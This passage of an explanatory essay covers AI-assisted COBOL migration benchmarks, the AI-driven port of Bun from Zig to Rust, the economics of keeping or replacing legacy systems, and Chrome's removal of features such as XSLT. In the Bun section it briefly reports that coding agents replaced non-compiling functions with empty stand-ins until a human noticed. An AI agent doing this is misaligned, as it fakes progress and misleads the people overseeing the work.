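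*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) checks AI-written documentation without a reference by extracting its claims and running the original program to see whether they are true. The result doesn't depend on another model's opinion, but running a program can only confirm what it does. Documentation could describe the December payment perfectly without establishing whether the agency owes the money.

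Swimm, a company that sells a rival tool, tested Claude Code with the Claude Opus 4.6 model on two public programs that calculate Medicare payments. The company argues that an analysis should give the same result every time, because a migration has no reliable baseline if two analyses of one program disagree. In *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, its co-founder Omer Rosenbaum argues that an analysis must capture every rule and condition. The pension routine supports his point, since a summary could be right about eleven months of the year and still miss the $25. But a competitor's test of two programs can't settle how well Claude Code does, and newer models have appeared since.

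*AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that lists the rules it finds in old code, including rules it only infers from defaults or error handling, and gives each a confidence score based on how clearly it could extract the rule. The instruction to add $25 would presumably score high because it is clear, but the score wouldn't help the agency work out whether it can stop adding the $25. An AI model that also searched old regulations, emails and change requests could read far more of them than a person could, and it might find the reason for the instruction, but only if someone wrote it down.

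### Scores for translation

Engineers can test a translation more directly by running both programs. The most useful independent results come from Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark in which a model rewrites a working program in another language and is scored on behaviour tests it has never seen. Ten of the forty source programs are in COBOL, some open-source and others written for the benchmark. The best model on 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.83 percent of the tests overall. Vals AI does not list COBOL scores separately, but its published averages and weights imply that each of the five leading models scored about 70 percent on the COBOL programs.

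Few owners would deploy a payment system that failed 30 percent of its tests. Perfect translations are rare even between modern languages. Vals AI reports that only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any program in the modern-language part of the benchmark, in six of 120 attempts. The models worked alone, however, and a real project would have engineers to fix the failures. Vals AI has since revised the benchmark's tests, so the scores may change.

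*COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports that a model trained specially on COBOL scored 83.91 percent on a different COBOL-to-Java test. Almost 98 percent of the translations compiled, so about one in seven compiled but did the wrong thing. These should worry an owner more than the translations that failed to compile, which nobody could put into service by accident.

Vendors' results need more caution. In *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation LLMs Augmented with Program Analysis*, IBM reports a median functional score above 75 percent for its own product on 30 programs, but a language model assigned the scores. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), also from IBM, acknowledges that such judges often lack enough knowledge of the mainframe software that COBOL programs use. *Legacy-Bench*, from Factory, which sells a coding agent, reports pass rates of only 16.9 to 42.5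 percent for a range of tasks in old languages. The agents it tested used models from early 2026 or before. They did worst at fixing COBOL bugs, because a faulty COBOL program often produces a wrong answer without any error message to guide the repair.

### The Bun port

Organisations have published little about the faults that remained after they used AI to migrate COBOL systems. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) documents an AI port between two modern languages in much more detail. It describes moving Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew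 the code would have needed a year.

Sumner created Bun and now works for its owner, Anthropic, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. He therefore has an interest in the story, but others can check some of it. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. The Rust version of Bun was evidently in wide use by July.

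Besides lowering cost, a port that takes days leaves little time for the original to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how ordinary rewrites fall behind because programmers keep adding features to the original that the new version then has to copy. A nine-month project can take two years this way. The Department of Defense has the same problem with System 3.

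Bun had an unusually good set of tests, with more than a million checks on each of the main platforms. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an instruction that looked the same in both languages stopped running in the released version, because Rust removes a certain kind of check there, along with any code inside it. In another, a temporary number left in the code lowered Bun's limit on filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The pension routine carries a similar risk, because a division that looks the same in Java can round differently.

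Bun also still had maintainers who knew the code. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, then watched the work for most of the 11 days. When some functions would not compile and the agents began replacing them with empty stand-ins, he noticed and changed their instructions. Someone new to the code might have missed this. In Naur's terms, the team still had the theory of the program, and the port kept the old structure to preserve that understanding. The team also wanted Bun to behave as before, so they seldom had to decide whether a strange behaviour was a rule or a mistake.

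Many old systems lack these advantages. Microsoft (2025) recommends building on test files in a COBOL migration "if test files still exist". The American Express team had no test files. It also had to imitate every outside system and use a COBOL compiler that might differ from the mainframe's. An owner can partly make up for this by recording tests while the old system still runs. The maintainers' knowledge is harder to replace, and System 3's ageing experts may not be available for much longer.

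## Deciding whether removal is worth its cost

An owner who knows who depends on an old system, and what it does for them, can estimate the cost of replacing it and decide whether to pay. A replacement usually costs a lot at the start and saves a little each year afterwards. To compare the two, economists convert the later savings into a present value, the amount that would be worth as much today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $1.05 next year has a present value of $1.

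The owner should replace the system if:

present value of savings > migration cost + (chance of failure × loss from failure)

The savings should include all the costs and risks that a new system would avoid, such as expensive specialists and security breaches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replacement would save $6 million a year forever. At a 5 percent discount rate, those savings are worth 6 / 0.05 = $120 million today. Migration costs $50 million, and a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million if it goes wrong adds $20 million to the expected cost. The total expected cost is $70 million, so replacement has an expected net gain of $50 million.

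This assumes that the owner repairs a failed attempt and that the $100 million covers the repair, so the savings arrive either way. If the owner instead gave up and kept the old system, the savings would arrive only 80 percent of the time and the expected gain would fall to $26 million. The chance of failure would also have to be below about 32 percent, rather than 70 percent, for replacement to pay.

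Suppose the manager counts only the next five years of savings, perhaps because the budget covers only five years or because somebody else will have the job by then. Those savings are worth about $26 million, far less than the $70 million cost of replacement, so the manager delays. Replacement would pay for itself only if the manager counted about 18 years of savings. The next manager will probably do the same calculation and delay again.

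If nothing else changes, delaying the replacement by a year reduces its value from $50 million to $47.6 million, a loss of only $2.4 million. Waiting is the right choice if better tools will cut the cost of migration by more than about $2.5 million over that year. But entrenchment raises the cost. If new dependents increase the total cost by 5 percent a year, it will grow from $70 million to $120 million in about 11 years. After that, replacement won't pay even for an owner who counts every future year.

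Under the rule, lower running costs can't justify modernising System 3, even if the work were certain to succeed. At 5 percent, the highest estimate of the savings is worth $52 million, and the work would cost at least $60 million. The case for modernising has to rest on security and on the approaching retirement of the people who understand the system, neither of which is valued in the department's savings estimate.

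### Who pays when the system goes

So far the owner has paid for everything. Suppose instead that the owner can switch the system off and keep the savings, while the dependents have to pay for the migration and bear any loss if it fails.

| Who pays | Years of savings counted | Value of savings ($ million) | Cost to owner ($ million) | Owner's gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | All | 120 | 70 | 50 |
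| Owner | Five | 26 | 70 | −44 |
| Dependents | All | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Dependents | Five | 26 | 0 | 26 |

If the dependents pay, even the short-sighted manager gains by removing the system at once. Removal is still worthwhile overall in this example because the owner gains more than the dependents lose. But the owner would also remove the system if the savings were worth only $10 million, which would leave the owner and dependents $60 million worse off overall. Similarly, when Azer Koçulu removed left-pad, other people had to deal with the broken installations. A company that hosts an AI model can also retire it and leave customers to rewrite whatever relied on it.

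The opposite problem arises if the dependents can block the removal. They would pay $70 million and get none of the savings, so they would refuse, although removal is worth $50 million overall. The owner could compensate them, and any payment between $70 million and $120 million would leave both sides better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people will strike such bargains whoever has the legal right to decide, provided that bargaining costs nothing. Bargaining over an old system can cost a great deal, because each of forty dependents may hold out for a larger share, and the owner can't compensate undeclared dependents.

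How long a system lasts therefore depends on who can remove it and who pays when it is removed, as well as on whether a better alternative exists. An owner who must pay to move everything that depends on a system will tend to keep it too long, while one who can walk away may remove a system that people still need.

### Switching costs and lock-in

The dependents' share of the cost of removal is their switching cost. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer attribute such costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat for a new supplier, such as training staff and converting records.

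Suppose moving to a rival would cost a customer $30 million. The current supplier can then charge up to $30 million more than the rival, in present value, before the customer would save money by leaving. Suppliers therefore offer new customers low prices and raise them later, a pattern that Farrell and Klemperer call "bargains-then-ripoffs". A customer who expects this may lose little, because the early discount offsets the higher price later. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes substitute for ordinary competition, but they think lock-in more often weakens competition and favours established firms.

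Many legacy systems have no outside supplier. An agency that wrote its own payroll program in 1975 got no introductory discount, and no vendor is overcharging it now, but it would still have to pay to move to a new system. If the new system is worth $20 million more than the old one and moving costs $30 million, the agency is $10 million better off staying, even though it is locked in.

Moving is harder when dependents also exchange data with each other. Forty programs might all work better with a new record format, but the first to adopt it would have to translate everything it sent to the other 39. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that the value of a choice rises with the number of others who make it. Each program's owner may sensibly wait for the others to switch first, which can keep all forty on the old format.

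### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can win a market through early luck. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses between technologies A and B. Half of them are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B. An adopter's payoff from a technology is:

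payoff = a + r × n

Here *a* is what the technology is worth to that type of adopter before anyone else uses it, *n* is the number of people who have already adopted it, and *r* is the value that each of them adds. If *r* is positive, there are increasing returns to adoption. For example, more users might mean more trained staff or better tools.

Take these invented payoffs, with *r* equal to 1:

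| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number using A | 8 + number using B |
| Type S | 8 + number using A | 13 + number using B |

Everyone using B would be better overall than everyone using A, because type S would gain 5 and type R would lose only 2.

Suppose the first eight adopters arrive in the order R, R, S, R, R, R, R, R. Each chooses the technology it naturally prefers, so seven use A and one uses B. The ninth adopter, of type S, would get 8 + 7 = 15 from A and 13 + 1 = 14 from B, so it chooses A despite its natural preference for B. That makes A even more attractive, and everyone who arrives later also chooses A.

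In this example, A takes over once it is six adopters ahead, and B takes over once it is three ahead. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to choose A or B. A, the worse technology overall, therefore has a 3 / (3 + 6), or one in three, chance of taking over, even though every adopter makes the best choice available on arrival.

This result holds only if returns keep increasing. If the benefit from other users stopped growing after four of them, type S could never get more than 12 from A and would always choose B. Arthur's adopters also choose only once and never leave, so his model explains why an old system keeps gaining dependents better than it explains why existing dependents stay.

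### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won through early accidents. Typewriter makers settled on it in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and schools then taught the same layout. August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days of full-time work, which, if right, means employers ignored an excellent investment for decades.

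In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found that the Navy's 1944 study had compared its groups of typists badly, and that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in it. A 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which manages federal offices, advised against retraining. Its typists needed weeks to recover their old speed on the Dvorak layout, and then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters distrust that study too, but nobody has shown convincingly that the layout is much faster, so QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology.

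Liebowitz and Margolis developed the general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Early events can affect which technology wins, and people may later regret a choice that was reasonable when they made it. To prove that lock-in is inefficient, one must also show that a better option was available, that people could have known about it, and that it was worth the cost of moving. They thought proven cases were rare, and they expected this because a large waste gives somebody an opportunity for profit. In the example above, the owner of technology B could pay the ninth adopter slightly more than 1 to choose B, and recover the money from later adopters.

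That reasoning is much weaker for a government payroll system. No investor can buy the system, pay to move its dependents and keep the savings. The shortage of proven cases is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the other technology had won. Still, their test is good, and System 3 does not pass it on running costs alone. Showing that keeping an old system is wasteful would usually require measuring what it costs people outside the organisation that owns it.

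### Unemployment benefits in 2020

All US states once ran their unemployment benefits on COBOL; 22 had moved to newer systems by 2020, and 28 had not. When the pandemic closed businesses that March, claims rose to record levels and Congress changed the rules on who could claim and how much they received. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete (2026) tried to measure whether people in the 28 states spent less because the old systems paid them late.

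He measured daily credit and debit card spending in each state relative to January 2020, using a dataset that covers about a tenth of all US card spending. He then compared how spending changed in the two groups of states after the national emergency began on 13 March, allowing for lasting differences between states and for anything that affected every state on the same day. Spending fell everywhere, but from that date until the end of the year it was down by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The gap opened in early April, reached 4.4 points eleven weeks into the emergency, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

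The 2.8-point estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 5.4. Navarrete also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, a thousand times, to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The real result was significant only at the 10 percent level in this test.

After the emergency began, the share of claims paid more than 70 days late also rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states than in the modernised ones. But the modernised states were slow too. On average, states paid about 19 percent of claims that late between June and December 2020, so a newer system did not prevent most of the delays.

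#### Why the estimate shrank

The study's main estimates have fallen since the 2021 draft. That draft's abstract, reproduced in Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, put the relative fall in card spending at 4.4 points and lost GDP at $181 billion, in 2012 dollars. Navarrete's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2024) reduced these to 2.8 points and $105 billion, in 2019 dollars. The May 2026 draft keeps the 2.8 points but lowers the GDP loss to $40 billion.

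The fall from 4.4 points to 2.8 probably reflects a control for politics. COBOL states leaned Democratic, and phone location data show that their residents stayed at home more during the pandemic, which would have reduced their spending regardless of how promptly the state paid benefits. In the 2026 draft, the gap is 4.1 points without that control and 2.8 once Navarrete allows for each state's Republican vote share in 2016. He does not explain the change, but 4.1 is so close to 4.4 that the 2021 draft may well have lacked the control. The control cannot account for the whole drop in the dollar estimate, because scaling $181 billion down in proportion still gives about $115 billion, and converting that to 2019 dollars would raise it.

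Most of the later drop from $105 billion to $40 billion comes from using a shorter period. The 2024 draft applied the 2.8 points to four-fifths of a year, and the 2026 draft applies them to the 121 days from April to July when Congress was adding $600 a week to benefits. That change alone would reduce $105 billion to about $43 billion.

Even 2.8 points looks large. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7 percent. Cards account for roughly half of consumption, so if other spending was unaffected, the COBOL effect is about 1.4 percent of total spending, or about half the supplement's effect. That is a lot to attribute to long delays on a few percent more of the claims. Navarrete points out that the official figures leave out the time people spent trying to file and would also leave out people who gave up. However, his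 evidence that more people gave up in COBOL states disappears when he controls for how generous each state's benefits were. A single vote share is also a crude measure of caution about the virus, so the 2.8 points may still include some of the effect of that caution.

#### COBOL as a proxy

Navarrete uses COBOL as a sign of an old system, which might also have a confusing website, no mobile version and a lot of manual work. The language itself did not make the payments late, since a COBOL program can do the same calculations as one in Java. A Financial Times article quoted on Slashdot makes the same distinction. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code that programmers had amended over 50 years. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. Staff had to handle each rejected claim, and the unit responsible grew from 16 people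 to 140.

If COBOL is only a sign of a badly run or underfunded agency, as one commenter argued when Slashdot posted the 2021 abstract, replacing the software would not have helped much. Navarrete found, however, that before the pandemic the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the modernised states, which one would not expect from generally poor administration. But an agency can run well in ordinary years and still lack the staff and money for a crisis, and the comparison can't separate the effect of such a shortage from the difficulty of changing old code.

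Navarrete's dissertation, *Essays on the Macroeconomic and Measurement Consequences of Government Systems* (2024), includes a study with three co-authors that uses the same division of states. The study finds 6.6 percent fewer business applications per head in the COBOL states between March and July 2020. This suggests that the harm extended beyond card spending, but it adds little independent support, because any other difference between the COBOL states and the rest could have affected both results.

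The comparison between states may also miss a harm that they all shared, because old systems helped to determine national policy. According to Navarrete, who spoke to an adviser to the Speaker of the House, many policymakers wanted to raise benefits as a proportion of each worker's former pay. Reprogramming the state systems to do that would have taken too long, so Congress gave everyone the same $600 a week. More than half of recipients then got more from benefits than they had earned at work.

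#### Applying the decision rule

Wisconsin signed a modernisation contract in 2021 worth up to $16.5 million. Navarrete multiplies that by 28 states to estimate that modernising them all would cost less than $500 million, compared with his figure of $40 billion for the loss. This comparison is too favourable to modernisation, because it assumes that every project stays on budget and that California's costs no more than Wisconsin's. It also compares a certain cost with the loss from a very rare event.

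The decision rule can account for how rare such a crisis is. Suppose a crisis on this scale has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. Avoiding a $40 billion loss is then worth an average of $400 million a year, which, continued indefinitely, has a present value of $8 billion at a 5 percent discount rate. If the real effect were only a quarter of Navarrete's estimate, avoiding it would still be worth $2 billion, four times his estimate of the cost. That leaves room for some large cost overruns, provided the new systems would have paid people faster. He cites work by Lachowska and colleagues showing that modernisation alone does not guarantee this.

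The states nevertheless had good reason to wait, because the agency that pays for a new system gets very little of the $8 billion. Most of it goes to unemployed people and the businesses where they shop, some of them in other states. A federal grant can correct this by moving part of the cost to the federal government, which represents all of them. Congress made up to $600 million available for modernising these systems after the pandemic, but cut that to $200 million in 2023.

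### When to keep the old system

Keeping an old system is the right choice if its remaining life is short. The manager who counted only five years of savings was short-sighted because the system would keep running after that. But if the law that requires the system expires in five years, the savings are worth only $26 million, and spending $70 million to get them would be a waste.

Keeping the old system can also be right if cheaper repairs would bring most of the benefit. Navarrete suggests that states could start by making it easy to reset a password, letting people file a whole claim on a phone, and offering information in more languages. In the invented example, suppose that $5 million of such repairs would bring $4 million of the $6 million in annual savings. The $4 million a year is worth $80 million, so the repairs would gain $75 million, compared with $50 million from full replacement.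 Replacing the system after the repairs would add only $2 million a year, worth $40 million, and would still cost $70 million.

A high risk that the replacement will fail is another good reason to keep a system, especially where failure would stop payments to people who live on them. The owner should then compare the risk of replacing the system now with the risk of having to replace it later, in a hurry, after the last person who understands it has left. A good record in ordinary years, like that of the COBOL states before 2020, can be misleading here, because a system can pay claims on time for decades and still be nearly impossible to change in the month when Congress rewrites the rules.

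An owner who keeps an old system should at least stop it from becoming harder to remove. The most direct way is to refuse new connections to it wherever there is an alternative. In the example where costs grew by 5 percent a year, an owner who stopped that growth could wait 11 years and still find replacement worthwhile.

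## Withdrawing a feature from a public interface

The owner of a web browser, an operating system or a file format often wants to withdraw one feature and keep everything else. This can be harder than closing a whole product. A company that closes a product usually has a list of customers it can write to, but a browser maker has no such list for a feature, because anyone can use it in a web page without telling the browser maker. Some of the people who published such pages have since abandoned them.

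The people who gain from the removal are also mostly different from the people who lose. If removing an old feature made a browser slightly safer, and this were worth one cent a year to each of three billion users, the total benefit would be $30 million a year. If 500 companies each had to spend $50,000 once to rewrite software that uses the feature, the total cost would be $25 million, so the removal would pay for itself within a year. But many of those companies would write to the browser maker to object, while no user would write about one cent. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise more easily than a large group whose members each have very little.

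A browser maker that decided what to remove based on complaints would therefore keep almost every feature. A browser maker could also remove too much, since it does not have to pay the $25 million itself.

### How Chrome removes a feature

Google builds its Chrome browser from Chromium, an open-source project that also supplies most of the code for Microsoft Edge. Under Chromium's rules, three engineers from a group called the API owners must approve any significant change that is known to break websites. Byers (2017), in *Blink principles of web compatibility*, reports that the API owners analysed more than 200 such proposals between April 2013 and March 2017 and approved some version of about 85 percent.

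A removal usually goes through these steps:

1. Engineers add a counter to Chrome, which anonymously records how many of the pages people visit use the feature. Google publishes the totals, according to Chromium's *Web compat analysis tools*.
2. They compare the share of page loads with rough thresholds and look at a sample of the affected sites.
3. They deprecate the feature, and Chrome starts showing a warning in the tools that web developers use.
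4. They switch it off in Chrome's test versions and wait for reports of broken sites.
5. They switch it off in the stable version, which most people use, but allow temporary exemptions. A website can register for a trial that turns the feature back on for its visitors, and a company can turn it back on for its own computers.
6. They end the exemptions and delete the code.

Byers's rule of thumb for the second step is that 0.1 percent of page loads is large, 0.001 percent is small but not trivial, and anything below about 0.00001 percent is trivial. He puts Chrome's traffic at 771 billion page loads a month, a figure that seems to date from 2016, so even small percentages represent many page loads.

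| Share of page loads | Page loads a month | Byers's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 771 million | Large |
| 0.001% | 7.7 million | Small but not trivial |
| 0.00001% | 77,000 | Trivial |

Chrome has become more cautious about withdrawing features. Jägenstedt (2014) wrote in *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal* that engineers then deprecated features used on less than about 0.03 percent of pages. By 2025 the usual threshold was 0.001 percent.

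Usage turns out to be a poor guide to how much trouble a removal will cause. Byers describes these cases, among others:

| What Chrome removed | Share of page loads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A way of embedding small drawings in a page | Over 0.01% | Some missing icons, but no reported problems for at least three releases |
| A dialog box that halts the page until the user answers | Under 0.006% | A great deal of trouble, especially inside companies |
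| Commands for editing the outlines of drawings | About 0.001% | Many complaints |
| Loading parts of a page over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol | 0.0003% | No complaints |
| Showing files from the browser's private storage in a frame | 0.0000008% | Severe failures on public kiosks, so Google restored it for some applications |

The last feature accounted for only about 6,000 page loads a month at Byers's traffic figure, yet its removal caused some of the worst damage. A missing icon is a nuisance, but the old dialog box had no good replacement. These cases show that the effect of a removal depends heavily on what happens to a page without the feature and whether its owner has a good substitute. Byers chose them because they were instructive, so they do not show how often the counters are misleading.

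The counters also miss many users. Companies often turn off the reporting, China blocks Google's servers, and other browsers built on Chromium do not report to Google. A program used only inside companies could be essential to thousands of people yet barely appear in the totals.

People tend to ignore warnings, so engineers sometimes contact the affected sites as well, but that may not work either. A library called hammer.js once had a bug that would have stopped many mobile sites from scrolling after a planned change to Chrome. Google's engineers contacted individual sites, with almost no effect. They then worked with the library's maintainers to publish simple instructions that were easy to find by searching. Almost all the affected sites were fixed within a week of the change reaching Chrome's stable version.

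Test versions cause a few failures early, while it is still easy to change the plan. Byers advises engineers to expect about a hundred times as much trouble in the stable version as they hear about in testing. But a lack of complaints during testing is little proof that a removal is safe, because companies rarely use the test versions.

### The removal of XSLT

XSLT (Extensible Stylesheet Language Transformations) is a language for turning XML, a text format for structured data, into something else, such as a readable web page. A news feed or a list of a site's pages might be in XML, with a line at the top that names the XSLT file the browser should use to display it. A script can also start the conversion in the browser. Browsers support only the first version of XSLT, from 1999.

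In October 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) formally proposed removing XSLT from Chrome. Chrome runs XSLT through libxslt, a library written in C, and programmers working in C can easily make mistakes that let an attacker take control of memory. Nobody maintained libxslt for about six months of 2025. An attacker can put XSLT on a malicious page and expose anyone who visits, however few legitimate sites use it.

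Freed acknowledged that scripts used XSLT on about 0.05 percent of page loads on average, fifty times the usual threshold. The measurements varied a lot, and Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser* gives a total of 0.02 percent. At 771 billion page loads a month, those shares are about 386 million and 154 million.

Freed estimated that about 75 percent of the sites that used XSLT showed no visible damage without it. Of the rest, 82 percent worked again after he added one line that loads a polyfill, a script that reproduces a missing browser feature. If traffic is spread across sites in the same proportions, the 0.05 percent figure implies that about 96 million page loads a month would visibly break without a fix, and that the polyfill couldn't repair about 17 million of them. Traffic is probably not spread that way, but the estimate shows why Google offered exemptions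 as well as a polyfill.

#### Objections

Freed described web developers' average opinion in public discussions as negative. Scripting News' *Saturday, September 26, 2026* (2026) complained that big companies think they own the web. Terence Eden, quoted in *Thursday, August 21, 2025* (2025), took no position on whether removal was a good idea but called the consultation a sham. Google had asked for opinions on 1 August 2025, started work on removal on 6 August despite overwhelming opposition, and proposed changing the web standard on 14 August.

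Meyer (2025), however, points out in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* that none of the browser makers was keen to keep XSLT. The teams behind Firefox and Safari both supported the proposal. Their support rebuts the charge that Google decided by itself, but does not address Eden's complaint about how little the public discussion mattered. The API owners approved the plan within five days. They asked Freed to switch XSLT off in test versions sooner and to report back after three months.

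Some developers suggested ways to keep old pages working. One asked why Chrome could not include the polyfill and run it whenever a page needed it, so that nobody would have to edit anything. An API owner replied that this would be much harder to build and maintain than it seemed. Another developer asked whether XSLT could return if somebody rewrote it in a safer language such as Rust. Freed said this was not the plan. Even a safe version would need engineers to maintain it for the benefit of a few sites, so security was evidently not the only consideration.

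The most difficult case came from a supplier of internet routers. Kharichev (2026) wrote in *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture* that his company had used XSLT since 2011 to display its systems' control pages. Some routers that rely on the same XML stay in use for 7 to 15 years, and many cannot receive updates. Replacing the pages would require building a second interface from scratch.

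Freed suggested adding the polyfill or, where nobody could change the equipment, installing a browser extension that does the same job. The extension could work for a company's own staff. It is a less convincing solution for a household with an old router, where someone would have to work out why the control page had stopped working and then find the extension.

#### The schedule and the result

| Date | Planned step |
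|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Chrome shows early warnings to developers |
| 2 December 2025 | Official deprecation |
| 10 March 2026 | Test versions begin switching XSLT off |
| 25 August 2026 | Exemptions become available for testing |
| 17 November 2026 | The stable version switches XSLT off, except for exempt sites and companies |
| 17 August 2027 | Exemptions end |

For most users, the November date was the shutdown date, the day a deprecated feature or service stops working. They had almost 13 months' notice, longer than companies usually give before retiring an AI model.

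Google switched off XSLT in Chrome 158 on 17 November 2026, as scheduled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken*. The most visible effect was on sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites provide for search engines. WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, had been using XSLT to display these lists as tables, and Chrome now showed the raw XML instead. Search engines were unaffected because they read the XML directly. WordPress had scheduled a fix for 8 December, three weeks after the shutdown.

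Microsoft, which makes its own browser, also had a product that relied on XSLT. In October it warned organisations that the removal could break the web page people use to reach remote desktops on Windows Server, according to the Chinese news report *微软紧急通知：谷歌 Chromium 下月移除 XSLT 支持，恐影响远程桌面 Web 访问* (IT之家, 2026). Administrators could turn XSLT back on with a company-wide setting. Microsoft planned to switch XSLT off by default in Edge in December and remove the company-wide setting in summer 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026). Firefox and Safari still supported XSLT in November.

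The security argument grew stronger on 9 November, when Google fixed a Chrome flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* traces the flaw to libxslt and credits the researcher Arni Hardarson with discovering it. International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) attributes the discovery to an anonymous researcher and credits Hardarson with a second, similar flaw. On either account, a malicious web page could have used the flaw to run code inside the browser.

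It is too early to count the failures, because the exemptions will protect some dependents until August 2027. Chrome's users will also not be fully safe from flaws in libxslt until Google ends the exemptions, because an attacker could presumably register a malicious site for the trial.

### Why JavaScript has no "flatten" method

Adding a feature can also break old programs. Byers describes how Chrome's engineers once made the name "Report" available to every web page. A search of archived pages suggested that the risk was very low, but a popular business application depended on that name not existing. The application failed when the change reached Chrome's stable version, and Google had to issue an emergency release.

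The committee that standardises JavaScript had a similar problem in 2018. It wanted to add a method called "flatten" to arrays, JavaScript's ordinary lists. The method would turn a nested list such as [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. When Firefox added it to a test version, at least one live website broke. The site used MooTools, an old library that added its own "flatten" method to arrays.

MooTools replaced the browser's "flatten" method with its own. It also kept a special kind of list for the elements of a page, and it used a loop to copy its array methods to that list. Browsers hide their built-in methods from such loops, while methods that a script adds are normally visible. Because the MooTools version of "flatten" replaced a built-in method, it stayed hidden and the loop skipped it. Any page that called "flatten" on the special list then failed.

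The committee could have told site owners to update MooTools, but many of the affected sites probably had no one maintaining them. It named the method "flat" instead, which had almost no drawbacks. JavaScript will keep this slightly less obvious name indefinitely because of a library that few new sites use.

### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one being visited, such as an advertising company's, whose code appears on thousands of sites. The company can use the cookie to recognise the same browser on all those sites and record what that person reads and buys.

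In January 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. It later moved the date to late 2023, then late 2024, then early 2025. In January 2024 it blocked the cookies for 1 percent of users as a test. In July it gave up the plan and said it would instead ask users to choose whether to allow the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea as well.

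The change was technically possible, since Apple's Safari had blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020. But Apple did not depend on web advertising, while Google was one of the largest advertising companies in the world. Google also had a great deal of information about people from its search engine and YouTube, and would still have it without the cookies. Its rivals relied on the cookies much more, so removing the cookies could have hurt them more than Google. Publishers who sold advertising space feared losing income.

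Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, including a promise not to remove the cookies until the regulator's competition concerns were resolved. Google had been developing replacements, called Privacy Sandbox, that would let advertisers target ads by broad interests without tracking individuals. Many advertising companies thought these worked less well and gave Google too much control. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of the replacements.

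Chrome's usual procedure could not settle a dispute like this, because usage counts can't show whether removing a feature protects privacy or helps one advertising company defeat the others. Each delay also made the next deadline less believable. Companies that prepared for the first deadline had spent money for nothing, and ignoring every deadline turned out to be the right choice.

### Two policies of permanent compatibility

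Some owners avoid these disputes by promising not to break existing programs. The developers of the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, have a rule against breaking "userspace", the ordinary programs that run on top of it. In 2012, an audio program failed after the kernel began returning a different error code, and a developer blamed the program. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied angrily that if a kernel change breaks a user's program, the fault is in the kernel.

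The rule makes it safer to install a new kernel, so people are more willing to accept security fixes. Because of Hyrum's law, it also obliges the developers to preserve behaviour they never promised, including some mistakes. They must also keep old interfaces after writing better ones. On 32-bit computers, for instance, many of Linux's original commands store the time as a number of seconds that will become too large for its field in January 2038. In 2019 the developers added versions with more room but kept the originals for programs that still call them.

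The rule does not protect drivers, the code that controls hardware, if their makers keep them outside the official Linux kernel. The kernel's developers can change the interfaces these drivers use at any time, and the makers have to update their drivers to match. The kernel's developers can also remove a feature if nobody complains. In 2022 they dropped the last support for a program format that Linux had largely abandoned in the 1990s. This test is practical, but it misses users who discover the problem only when they upgrade years later.

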